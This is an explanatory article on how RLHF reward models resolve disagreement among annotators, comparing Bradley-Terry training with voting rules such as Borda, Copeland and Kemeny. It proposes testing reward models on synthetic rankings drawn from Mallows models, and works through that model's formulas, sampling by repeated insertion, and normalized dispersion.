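# Testing how reward models aggregate conflicting feedback with synthetic rankings from the Mallows and Plackett-Luce models

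## Why test a reward model on artificial preferences?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that score higher. To train the reward model, human annotators compare responses, and the model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Annotators often disagree, but the model gives each response only one score, so it cannot represent their opinions separately. Training therefore resolves their disagreements by some rule, even if nobody chose it.

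Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. Researchers in the field often test voting rules on artificial voters, whose rankings they generate from a probability model. The Mallows and Plackett-Luce models are two common choices. Testing a reward model on artificial annotators of the same kind could show which rule it follows to settle disagreement and when that rule goes wrong.

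### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) documents in detail the version of the pipeline that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. For each prompt, OpenAI collected four to nine responses and asked a labeler to rank them. It then split each ranking into pairs, which gives 6 comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. About 40 contractors did the labeling, and the reward model's dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. The reward model was a language model with its last layer removed and a single number as its output.

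The training objective rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in a few lines. Each response i has a score r(i), and the probability that an annotator prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Only gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. For each comparison in the data, training tries to reduce the loss

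−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is close to zero when the chosen response already scores far above the rejected one and grows steadily when the order is wrong.

Suppose five annotators compare the same two responses and three prefer the first. Three labels push the score gap up and two push it down. The total loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share of 60%, at a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With only two responses, the scores therefore preserve how the group split, though not who was on which side, but with three responses they can fail to preserve even the split.

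### Five annotators, three responses

Imagine that a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job and start a business. Response A recommends doing it, response B lays out the considerations on each side, and response C declines to advise. Three annotators like a straight answer and rank the responses A, B, C. Two others think that a recommendation is the worst thing a chatbot could offer here, and they rank them B, C, A. (The example and the figures computed from it are original illustrations, not published results.)

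A collection of rankings like this, one per annotator over the same responses, is called a preference profile. This one contains fifteen pairwise judgments, in which A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0.

No set of scores reproduces all three results. To match the first two, A would have to score 0.41 above both B and C. B and C would then have equal scores, yet every annotator prefers B to C. With A's score set to 0, minimizing the loss over the fifteen judgments gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24, so B ranks first. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A.

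Whether that is a mistake depends on the voting rule one has in mind:

- The **Condorcet winner** is an item that a majority prefers to each other item, where one exists. Here it is A.
- The **Copeland rule** ranks items by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so the order is A, B, C.
- The **Borda count** ranks items by their average rate of winning against the other items. A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2, so the order is B, A, C. Awarding 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place gives the same totals.
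- The **swap distance** between two rankings, also called Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs that they order differently. The rankings A, B, C and B, C, A differ on two of their three pairs, so their distance is 2.
- The **Kemeny rule** picks the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the profile. The order A, B, C is at distance 0 from three annotators and 2 from each of the others, a total of 4. The order B, A, C totals 5 and every other order more, so Kemeny picks A, B, C.

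The reward model agrees with Borda and not with the majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that, under idealized conditions, Bradley-Terry training always orders responses by their Borda counts. It also points out that many developers replace the individual labels with the majority's choice before training, which changes the rule to Copeland. In the example, this step would move A to the top.

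Later training can magnify even a small lead like 0.31. In the standard formula that Halpern and colleagues use, reinforcement learning multiplies a response's original probability by e^(βr), up to a common constant, where r is the response's reward score and β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. At β = 10, if two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.31, the higher-scoring one becomes roughly 21 times as likely as the other.

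### Error, or a difference in values?

Whether A or B should have won depends on why the annotators disagree. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) contrast two views of voting. In the first, some candidates really are better than others, votes are noisy estimates of that quality, and the purpose of voting is to recover it. In the second, people want different things, and the purpose is to find a good compromise.

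Suppose the three responses are summaries of a news story, one order is correct, and annotators sometimes make mistakes. In the 18th century, Condorcet studied a model of this kind in which each voter orders each pair correctly with the same probability p, above one half. The order most likely to be correct is then the one that contradicts the fewest judgments. As Conitzer and Sandholm recount, Young showed two centuries later that this is the order the Kemeny rule picks. In the five-annotator profile, A, B, C contradicts four judgments and B, A, C contradicts five. If p is 0.7, the judgments are about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as probable under the first order as under the second, which is weak evidence in favour of A.

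Even if a right answer exists, though, Kemeny is not always the best rule for estimating it. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that every rule that awards points by position, including Borda, is the best estimator under some noise model in which voters err independently. The right rule therefore depends on how people make mistakes.

In the career question, the two annotators who ranked A last may not have made a mistake. They may believe that chatbots should not nudge people into risky decisions, in which case more careful labeling would not change their answer. There is a case for B because everyone ranks it first or second, and for A because most people want it. Choosing between them is a value judgment. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, makes the same point about voting rules in general.

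Halpern and colleagues describe standard practice in reward modelling as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. Some evidence supports this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and taking the most common label among three of them raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Individual mistakes cancelling out would explain the increase, but so would the researchers happening to share the majority's taste.

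Agreement rates alone cannot show whether disagreement between labelers is noise or a real difference in preferences. The InstructGPT labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That rate would result if everyone held the same opinion and mislabeled about 16% of pairs at random, or if nobody made mistakes and a fixed 16% of people held the opposite opinion on every pair. Filtering out the minority labels would remove errors in the first case but discard real opinions in the second. Lambert still lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as signal as an open question in the field.

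### The case for social choice, and where the fit is poor

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose the aggregation rule deliberately. They write that fitting a reward model to data from diverse people amounts to a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues, from the economics of choice, that pooling comparisons from many evaluators "does not recover a neutral 'human preference'", only a score that depends on how the data were sampled and fitted.

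Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled choice to make the system fairer and more widely accepted, and to improve its answers on questions of fact, since many judges are less likely to miss something important. One of their proposals is to have a jury rank the responses to each prompt, merge the rankings with an explicit voting rule, and only then train the reward model.

Artificial preferences also show how much the result can depend on the aggregation rule. In one profile of 23 voters, each of three items wins under a different reasonable method. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner. Borda gives the order C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first places, gives A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest of the three majorities, gives B, C, A.

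Voting theory does not carry over to reward models unchanged, however. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list four differences of setting:

| | Social choice | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Fixed and finite, like candidates in an election | An infinite space of prompts and responses, from which annotators see samples |
| Inputs | A fixed set of voters, who often rank everything | Annotators, not always representative, who compare pairs from a small subset |
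| Goal | One winner or a few | A function that scores any response, including new ones |
| Evaluation | Axioms, or the utility lost by the outcome | Performance on all possible prompts and responses |

Dai and Fleisig split the reward model's task into generalization (extending known preferences to new responses) and aggregation (deciding what to do when people disagree). They argue that RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with generalization. An artificial preference profile over a fixed set of responses is useful because it isolates aggregation, but for the same reason it reveals little about generalization.

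### What real feedback leaves out

One problem with studying aggregation on real data is that many datasets have too few labels per response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two independent annotators for every response, and many open datasets did not meet this requirement, some because their annotators each rated different responses. Of the four datasets it used, one originally had a single labeler for most comparisons, and another used reward models as "annotators".

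Better public datasets do exist, with several annotations per comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them, including MultiPref. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two experts and two crowdworkers from a pool of 227 people. *ResponseRank* keeps only one randomly chosen label per comparison for training, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

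Even four labels are often too few to identify the majority preference. If 60% of a population prefers A to B, four randomly chosen annotators produce a majority for A only 48% of the time; they tie 35% of the time and favour B the remaining 18%. A researcher therefore often can't tell whether a reward model sided with the majority of the population.

Groups are even harder to detect. Halpern and colleagues note that when each annotator contributes a single comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50–50 result. Telling them apart requires at least two answers from the same person, and pooled datasets do not always preserve who gave which answer.

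There may also be no correct order to check against. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of RLHF on language models, reported that its comparisons lacked "unambiguous ground truth" and that labelers who understood the task in similar ways still disagreed significantly. According to Lambert, the response an annotator chose is often merely better than the alternative shown, rather than a correct answer.

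### What artificial profiles supply

The proposal is to test reward models on synthetic annotators. An experimenter picks a central ranking of, for example, six responses, draws a few thousand complete rankings around it from a Mallows model, one per annotator, and trains a reward model on the pairwise comparisons they imply. The experimenter can then compare the order of the model's scores with the central ranking and with the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny orders of the sampled rankings. The experimenter can also raise disagreement from none to complete while holding everything else fixed, or delete all but one label per pair to measure the effect of sparse data alone.

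The ground truth depends on whether the test treats disagreement as error or as a difference in values. If disagreement is error, the central ranking is correct, and a good reward model recovers it. If disagreement reflects values, the experimenter can mix groups with different central rankings. No single ranking is then correct, but the experimenter knows each group's size and opinion, and can check which voting rule the reward model's scores follow and which group that rule disadvantages.

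This test combines ranking generators and voting rules from computational social choice with the training procedure from reward modelling. It is not an established method in either field. Conitzer and colleagues described the communities behind their agenda as "so far mostly disjoint", but the two fields have begun to overlap. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trains a language model with an objective that includes a relative of the Mallows model. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) fits a Mallows model to 15,000 rankings of five finished language models, alongside Borda, Copeland and Kemeny scores. Neither paper uses artificial rankings to test how a reward model aggregates preferences.

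The closest precedent for this method comes from the evaluation of AI agents. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) drew a true ranking of agents at random, used a Mallows model to generate a different ranking for each task, and measured how quickly various methods recovered the true ranking, partly by swap distance. Plackett-Luce data gave consistent results. One of the methods was Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Elo performed about as well as a newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, on the artificial data, but the newer method was significantly better on real results from Atari games.

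## How does the Mallows model generate rankings?

The Mallows model generates random rankings around one central ranking, which is the most likely result. Each pair of items that a ranking orders differently from the central one makes that ranking less likely by the same factor. Colin Mallows proposed the model in 1957. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, found it in 28.5% of the papers they surveyed that ran experiments on ranked ballots. Only drawing rankings uniformly at random was more common.

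### The formula

The experimenter chooses a central ranking of m responses and a dispersion parameter φ between 0 and 1. If a ranking v has swap distance s from the central ranking, its probability is

P(v) = φ^s / Z.

Z is the normalizing constant, the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. By definition it is the sum of φ^s over all possible rankings, of which ten responses already have 3.6 million. Fortunately the sum collapses into a short product, which Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, write as

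Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) … (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

At φ = 0 every annotator returns the central ranking. At φ = 1 the distance has no effect and all rankings are equally likely, a case that social choice researchers call impartial culture. With φ = 0.5, each additional disagreement halves the probability. For three responses with central ranking A, B, C, the constant is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, and the whole distribution fits in a table:

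| Ranking | Swap distance | φ^s | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

The third column adds up to 2.625, as it should. Even at this moderate setting, 62% of annotators hold a ranking other than the central one, and about one in 21 holds its reverse.

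Many papers write the model as e^(−λs) divided by Z, with λ = −ln φ, so φ = 0.5 becomes λ = 0.693. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The notation becomes confusing when a paper calls the parameter in the exponent φ as well. *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (2021) does this, writing e^(−φs), where a larger φ means more agreement. A value of 0.5 in that notation equals 0.607 in the notation used here, and a value of 0 means complete disorder instead of unanimity. Boehmer and colleagues warn about the different range of values, which is a good reason to print the formula next to any reported φ.

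### Where the formula comes from

Mallows explained the model as the result of pairwise comparisons. An annotator compares every pair of responses separately, and each answer agrees with the central ranking with the same probability p, which is above one half. If the answers form a consistent ranking, the annotator submits it. If they contain a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), the annotator discards all the answers and starts again.

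A ranking at swap distance s from the central ranking results when exactly s comparisons disagree with the central ranking and the rest agree. Each disagreement replaces a factor of p with 1 − p, so the ranking's probability is proportional to ((1 − p)/p)^s. This is the Mallows model with φ = (1 − p)/p. The annotators in the table therefore agree with the central ranking on two-thirds of their initial comparisons. As Lu and Boutilier point out, this is also Condorcet's model of voters who make mistakes, extended to any number of alternatives.

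This explanation treats differences between rankings as errors, but the formula can describe differences in taste equally well. Lu and Boutilier use it for populations whose members have "genuinely distinct preferences".

Generating data this way is impractical because any attempt that contains a cycle must be discarded. At φ = 0.5, cycles occur in 22% of attempts with three responses and 96% with six. With ten responses, only about one attempt in 280,000 produces a valid ranking.

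### Building a ranking by insertion

*The Repeated Insertion Model for Rankings* (Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter, 2004) introduced a method that discards no samples. It takes the responses in their central order, best first, and inserts them one at a time into a list.

When the i-th response arrives, the list has i possible positions for it. The bottom position agrees with the central ranking, since everything already on the list is supposed to be better. Each place higher puts the newcomer above one more response that should beat it, and multiplies the probability by φ. The probability of inserting it at position j, counted from the top, is therefore

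φ^(i−j) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1)).

For four responses and φ = 0.5, the insertion probabilities are:

| Response | Bottom | One place up | Two places up | Three places up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | | | |
| B | 0.667 | 0.333 | | |
| C | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | |
| D | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 |

A reader can sample a ranking by hand by drawing three random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.81, 0.35 and 0.74, and reading each row from the left.

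1. A starts the list.
2. For B, 0.81 is more than 0.667, so B goes one place up. The list is B, A.
3. For C, 0.35 is less than 0.571, so C goes to the bottom. The list is B, A, C.
4. For D, 0.74 lies between 0.533 and 0.800 (the sum of the first two entries), so D goes one place up. The result is B, A, D, C.

This ranking reverses two pairs, A–B and C–D. Its probability was 0.333 × 0.571 × 0.267, or 0.051. The original formula, 0.5² / (1.5 × 1.75 × 1.875), gives the same answer.

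The agreement holds for every ranking because each swap contributes one factor of φ to the numerators, whose product is therefore φ^s, and the denominators always multiply to Z. Lu and Boutilier use this argument to prove that the method samples from the Mallows model, and it also proves the product formula for Z.

People may rank things in a loosely similar way. In *Minimizing Time-to-Rank*, Li, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) found that crowdworkers dragging items into order used strategies that closely resembled selection sort or insertion sort. This shows how people arrange a list, but gives little evidence about whether their disagreements follow a geometric law.

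### How often one response beats another

Reward models train on pairs of responses, so the most important quantity is the probability that an annotator places one response above another. In the Mallows model, this probability depends only on φ and on how many places apart the two responses are in the central ranking. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, credit this result to Mallows. Once A and B have been inserted, later insertions never change their relative order, so adding worse responses to the central ranking has no effect on how often A beats B. The swap distance stays the same when all the rankings are reversed, so adding better responses has no effect either, and only the responses between A and B matter.

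For neighbours, the probability that the better one comes first is 1/(1 + φ), which is just the chance that B goes below A at the second insertion. For responses two places apart, the table of six rankings is enough. A precedes C in A, B, C, in A, C, B and in B, A, C, whose weights are 1, φ and φ, so the probability is

(1 + 2φ) / ((1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)).

At φ = 0.5 these come to 0.667 and 0.762. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, use a compact formula that covers any distance d when φ lies strictly between 0 and 1:

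(d + 1)/(1 − φ^(d+1)) − d/(1 − φ^d).

| Places apart | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.762 | 0.592 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.838 | 0.628 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 0.895 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.934 | 0.695 |

Mallows's imaginary annotator is equally reliable on every pair, but discarding cycles makes the rankings more accurate for items that are further apart. Suppose that φ = 0.5 and the annotator wrongly puts C above A. If the other two comparisons are both right, which happens four times in nine, the result is a cycle and is discarded. When the annotator orders A and C correctly, a cycle arises only if both other comparisons are wrong, which happens one time in nine. Discarding cycles therefore removes a larger share of the errors on the A–C pair than of the correct answers.

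*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) includes a proof that the farther apart two items are in the central ranking, the more likely a sampled ranking is to put them in the same order. This probability is above one half even for neighbours when φ is below 1, so in a large enough sample every pairwise majority agrees with the central ranking and there are no majority cycles. A longer list also shows more agreement overall at the same φ, because more of its pairs are far apart. Normalized dispersion corrects for this.

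Hiding the best or worst response in the central ranking from the annotators after sampling leaves a Mallows model with the same φ, but hiding one from the middle generally does not. If the central ranking is A, B, C, D, φ = 0.5, and B is hidden, A beats C 76% of the time and C beats D 67% of the time. Both pairs are now neighbours in the central ranking, so a Mallows model would give them the same probability.

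### Estimating the central ranking

Suppose that the annotators' rankings are known but the central ranking is not. If n annotators rank independently, the probability of their profile is φ raised to the total swap distance from the central ranking, divided by Z^n. Z is the same for every candidate centre and φ is below 1, so the profile is most probable when the total distance is smallest. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance, so it gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre without requiring φ to be known.

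The most likely ranking does not always start with the response that is most likely to be best, however. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, observed that the Borda count sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best alternative, and the earlier profile of five annotators (three with the ranking A, B, C and two with B, C, A) happens to illustrate it. Assume that all six central rankings were equally likely beforehand. A comes first in two of them, whose total distances from the profile are 4 and 9. B comes first in two others, with totals of 5 and 6. At φ = 0.8, adding up the probabilities gives B a 44% chance of being the best response and A a 41% chance, even though A, B, C is still the most likely single ranking. The lead changes hands at a φ of about 0.68. (These figures are calculations for this example, not published results.)

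The reward model fitted to that profile ranked B first, contrary to the Kemeny rule. If the annotators' rankings are noisy enough versions of one true ranking, B was the better guess for the top place, which matters most for reinforcement learning.

Finding the Kemeny ranking can also be very hard. When the majorities form no cycle, it is the majority order. When they do, any ranking must overrule some of them, and finding the set with the smallest total margin means looking at all the responses together. Six responses have only 720 possible orders, which a computer can check quickly, but 20 have about 2.4 × 10^18. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

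More surprisingly, the problem stays hard with very few annotators. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that it is hard with four rankings and asked about three, a case that remained open for 25 years. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, proved in July that it is also hard with three. The proof's central construction came from OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the same result and explicitly extended it to estimating the centre of a Mallows model. The problem is easy with one ranking, and also with two, because either annotator's ranking is then optimal.

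These theorems concern the worst case. A large sample from a single Mallows model is close to the best case, because its majorities tend to match the centre. Madarasi also shows that the problem is easy if more than two-thirds of the annotators agree on every pair, because the majority order is then the only Kemeny ranking. Neighbouring responses reach that level of agreement when φ is below 0.5, so a large enough profile will almost certainly meet the condition. Hard cases are more likely to come from small samples, high dispersion or several groups with different centres.

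### What the model assumes, and what relaxes it

A single Mallows model has only one centre, so it does not fit a population with two camps. In the five-annotator profile, 40% of people hold the ranking B, C, A and nobody holds B, A, C. No Mallows model centred on A, B, C can reproduce this, because B, A, C is closer to the centre and must have at least as high a probability as B, C, A. A mixture of Mallows models avoids this problem by giving each group its own centre, dispersion and share of the population.

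The model also gives every annotator the same φ, so a careful expert and a distracted crowdworker are equally likely to depart from the central ranking. *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* relaxes this assumption by letting rankers differ in reliability. A simulation can do the same by drawing a separate φ for each annotator before sampling their ranking.

Dispersion can also vary between prompts. People agree far more on the answer to "1 + 1 = ?" than on the best American city to live in. Chen and colleagues account for this in language-model training by giving each prompt its own dispersion, which they estimate from how uncertain a pretrained model is about the next word. The estimate matched the true dispersion in simulated Mallows data, but a language model's uncertainty is at best an indirect measure of how much human annotators would disagree.

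The Mallows model also penalizes a swap of adjacent responses equally anywhere in the ranking. In the table for three responses, exchanging the top two is as likely as exchanging the bottom two. But annotators may well agree on the best response and order the rest almost at random. The generalized Mallows model, which Fligner and Verducci introduced in 1986, allows for this with a separate dispersion parameter for each position. It is as if the annotator filled the ranking from the top, with a penalty at each position for every better response passed over. With φ = 0.2 for first place and 0.8 for second, A comes first 81% of the time, and B and C follow in nearly random order. The ranking A, C, B is then four times as likely as B, A, C.

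The extra parameters add little computation, because the normalizing constant is still a product with one factor per position, as *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (2012) shows. The greater danger is having too many parameters for the data, and *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* describes the generalized model as "in many cases too flexible". *Optimal Learning of Mallows Block Model* (2019) offers a compromise between a single dispersion parameter and one for every position. Lu and Boutilier describe another option, a weighted swap distance that penalizes misplacing some responses more than others, and show that repeated insertion can still sample from the resulting model.

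A bigger change is to replace the swap distance. Spearman's distance adds up the squares of how far each response has moved, so one long move counts more than several short ones with the same total length. From A, B, C, the Spearman distance is 2 to A, C, B and 6 to B, C, A, while the swap distances are 1 and 2. However, the normalizing constant no longer has a simple formula. *Clustered Mallows Model* (2024) notes this difficulty for both Spearman's distance and the footrule, which adds up the moves without squaring them. It hardly matters for six responses, since a computer can list all 720 rankings and add up their weights.

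Chen and colleagues show that Spearman's version arises from the same process of comparing pairs and discarding cycles, except that the annotator's reliability on each pair is a logistic function of the distance between the two responses in the central ranking. Before cycles are discarded, the annotator therefore follows a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, which links this version to reward modelling.

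## Why does the same dispersion value mean different things for 4 and for 50 responses?

The dispersion parameter φ sets the penalty for each pair of responses that an annotator orders differently from the central ranking, not the total amount of disagreement. Four responses form 6 pairs, while 50 form 1,225. At the same φ, annotators disagree about a much smaller share of the pairs in the longer list, so an experimenter who adds responses without changing φ also makes the annotators agree more.

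### The expected number of swaps

For φ below 1, the average swap distance between the central ranking and a sampled ranking of m responses is

E = mφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to m. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy credit this formula to Diaconis and Ram. With φ = 0.5 and four responses, the first term is 4 and the sum is 1 + 0.667 + 0.429 + 0.267, or about 2.36, which leaves 1.64 swaps.

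A completely random ranking orders half of the pairs differently from the central one, so its expected distance is m(m − 1)/4. Dividing E by this number gives the normalized distance, 4E/(m(m − 1)), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the rankings are random. At φ = 0.5 the formula gives:

| Responses | Pairs | Expected swaps | Expected swaps in a random ranking | Normalized distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
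| 4 | 6 | 1.64 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 36 | 6.28 | 18 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 45 | 7.27 | 22.5 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 47.3 | 612.5 | 0.08 |

The difference is large even between four and nine responses, the range that OpenAI's labelers ranked for InstructGPT.

The last column keeps falling because, under repeated insertion, each new response is placed above fewer than φ/(1 − φ) better ones on average, regardless of the list's length. At φ = 0.5 this limit is one, so the fiftieth response is placed above about one of the 49 better responses, compared with 24.5 in a random ranking. The expected number of swaps therefore grows at most in proportion to m, but the number of pairs grows with the square of m, so the normalized distance tends to zero for any fixed φ below 1.

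This affects a common measure of reward models, the share of human comparisons they predict correctly. At φ = 0.5, a reward model that had learned the central ranking perfectly would correctly predict 73% of individual comparisons among four responses, 84% among ten and 96% among 50. The model would seem to get better with longer lists, but its accuracy would rise only because annotators agreed with the central ranking more often.

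### Normalized dispersion

*Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021) proposed choosing the normalized distance first and calculating φ from it. This distance is now usually written norm-φ. A norm-φ of 0.5 means that annotators depart from the central ranking half as much as random rankings would, whatever the number of responses.

No simple formula is known for getting from norm-φ back to φ, but a binary search finds it quickly, because the normalized distance always rises with φ. Take ten responses and a target of 0.5:

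1. Try φ = 0.5. The normalized distance is 0.32, which is too low, so the answer lies between 0.5 and 1.
2. Try 0.75, the midpoint. The distance is 0.63, which is too high, so the answer lies between 0.5 and 0.75.
3. Try 0.625. The distance is 0.46, so the answer lies between 0.625 and 0.75.

Each step halves the interval, so ten steps are enough to find φ to within about 0.001. Here φ is 0.653. The experimenter then samples rankings with that value as usual.

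The table below lists the φ needed for three levels of disagreement. The values for 10, 50 and 100 responses come from Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, and those for four are calculated here.

| norm-φ | 4 responses | 10 responses | 50 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.189 | 0.360 | 0.734 | 0.846 |
| 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.653 | 0.899 | 0.946 |
| 0.8 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.965 | 0.982 |

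Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy prove that at a fixed norm-φ between 0 and 1, m(1 − φ) approaches a constant as the number of responses m grows. For long lists, doubling the number of responses therefore roughly halves the gap between φ and 1. In the middle row, the gap shrinks from 0.101 to 0.054.

The 2021 paper's parameter, rel-φ, is easy to confuse with norm-φ. The paper divided by the total number of pairs instead of half of them, so rel-φ is half of norm-φ, and random rankings have a rel-φ of 0.5.

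### What each version holds steady

If one measures structure by the normalized swap distance, the structure of profiles generated with the same φ changes with the number of alternatives, and drawing φ uniformly between 0 and 1 does not evenly cover the range from full agreement to random rankings. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy argue that many experiments rest on the opposite assumptions, which researchers rarely state.

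One could reasonably prefer another measure, such as how often the best response comes first. The classic version, with φ fixed, keeps that probability nearly constant, and it approaches 1 − φ as the list grows. But no version preserves every property. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy prove that if a property moves steadily in one direction as φ rises, and fixing φ makes it settle at a different level for each φ, then fixing norm-φ makes it approach the same limit for every norm-φ strictly between 0 and 1. The same result holds with φ and norm-φ swapped.

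This is because holding norm-φ fixed at any value above zero requires φ to approach 1 as the list grows, so φ eventually exceeds any fixed value below 1. The following figures, calculated from the Mallows model's formulas, show the effect in practice.

| | φ = 0.5, 4 responses | φ = 0.5, 50 responses | norm-φ = 0.5, 4 responses | norm-φ = 0.5, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized swap distance | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
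| Best response comes first | 53% | 50% | 57% | 10% |
| A response beats the next one down | 67% | 67% | 69% | 53% |
| Best response beats the worst | 84% | over 99.9% | 87% | 98% |

The last row matters for training pipelines that sample several responses and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. *Beyond Pairwise* describes this practice as common in academic alignment research. In a simulation of such a pipeline with a fixed φ, adding responses would make the labels on the remaining pair almost noise-free.

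Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) proved in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* that no measure of distance between profiles can meet two requirements together. The measure would have to match the usual swap-based distance for profiles of equal size, and it would have to ignore size in all three of these simple cases: everyone agrees, two equal camps hold opposite rankings, or every possible ranking occurs equally often. "The same disagreement with more responses" therefore has no single meaning, and an experimenter has to say which property stays the same.

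### Football teams, songs and cyclists

Which property stays steady in real rankings is an empirical question. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy looked for an answer in three collections whose profiles vary widely in size:

- Media outlets rank American college football teams every week. Some rank only the upper division, with 118 to 132 teams, and others rank both divisions together, with 239 to 258.
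- Spotify publishes a daily list of its top 200 songs in each country. Each profile covers one country for one month and keeps only the songs that appear every day.
- Each stage of the Tour de France ranks the cyclists. Each profile covers one year's race and keeps only the riders who finished every stage.

The researchers measured how far each profile was from unanimity, using how often each alternative appeared in each position. They chose this measure because real data has no known central ranking, and computing the Kemeny ranking as a substitute would be too slow. In all three collections, the distance stayed about the same as the number of alternatives grew. Under the classic Mallows model with φ fixed, it would fall toward zero.

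In the Spotify data, the estimated φ was around 0.6 for profiles with 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 for profiles with 160 songs. Both convert to a norm-φ of about 0.10 with the formula above, so the higher φ is not evidence that listeners' habits are less stable when the list is longer.

In a further check using football rankings, the team with the most first places received 59% of them in the shorter rankings and 49% in the longer ones. Under the classic model, this share would stay nearly constant. The team's average position, as a share of the length of the list, hardly changed. When the researchers cut the longer rankings down to the upper division, the share of first places rose to 63%, so the drop did not come from a difference between the two sets of outlets.

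This is good evidence against a fixed φ in these settings, but they differ from reward modelling. All three collections have something like a true order behind them (strength, popularity or fitness), and most of the lists are much longer than the four to nine responses an annotator might rank. The swap distance may also be the wrong measure for some of this data. Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, fitted a version in which each item's displacement is raised to a power learned from the data. The power was about 0.44 for college football and 1.09 for basketball, which means large displacements were relatively more common in football. Matching norm-φ reproduces the amount of disagreement, but not necessarily the mix of small and large displacements.

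### Where do the extra responses come from?

For a reward model, the choice between the two versions depends on where the extra responses come from. If a developer samples more responses from the same language model at the same settings, the new ones can land anywhere in the central ranking. Neighbouring responses are then closer in quality, and annotators should find them harder to tell apart. The normalized version reproduces this effect. At norm-φ = 0.5, agreement on neighbouring responses falls from 69% with four responses to 53% with 50.

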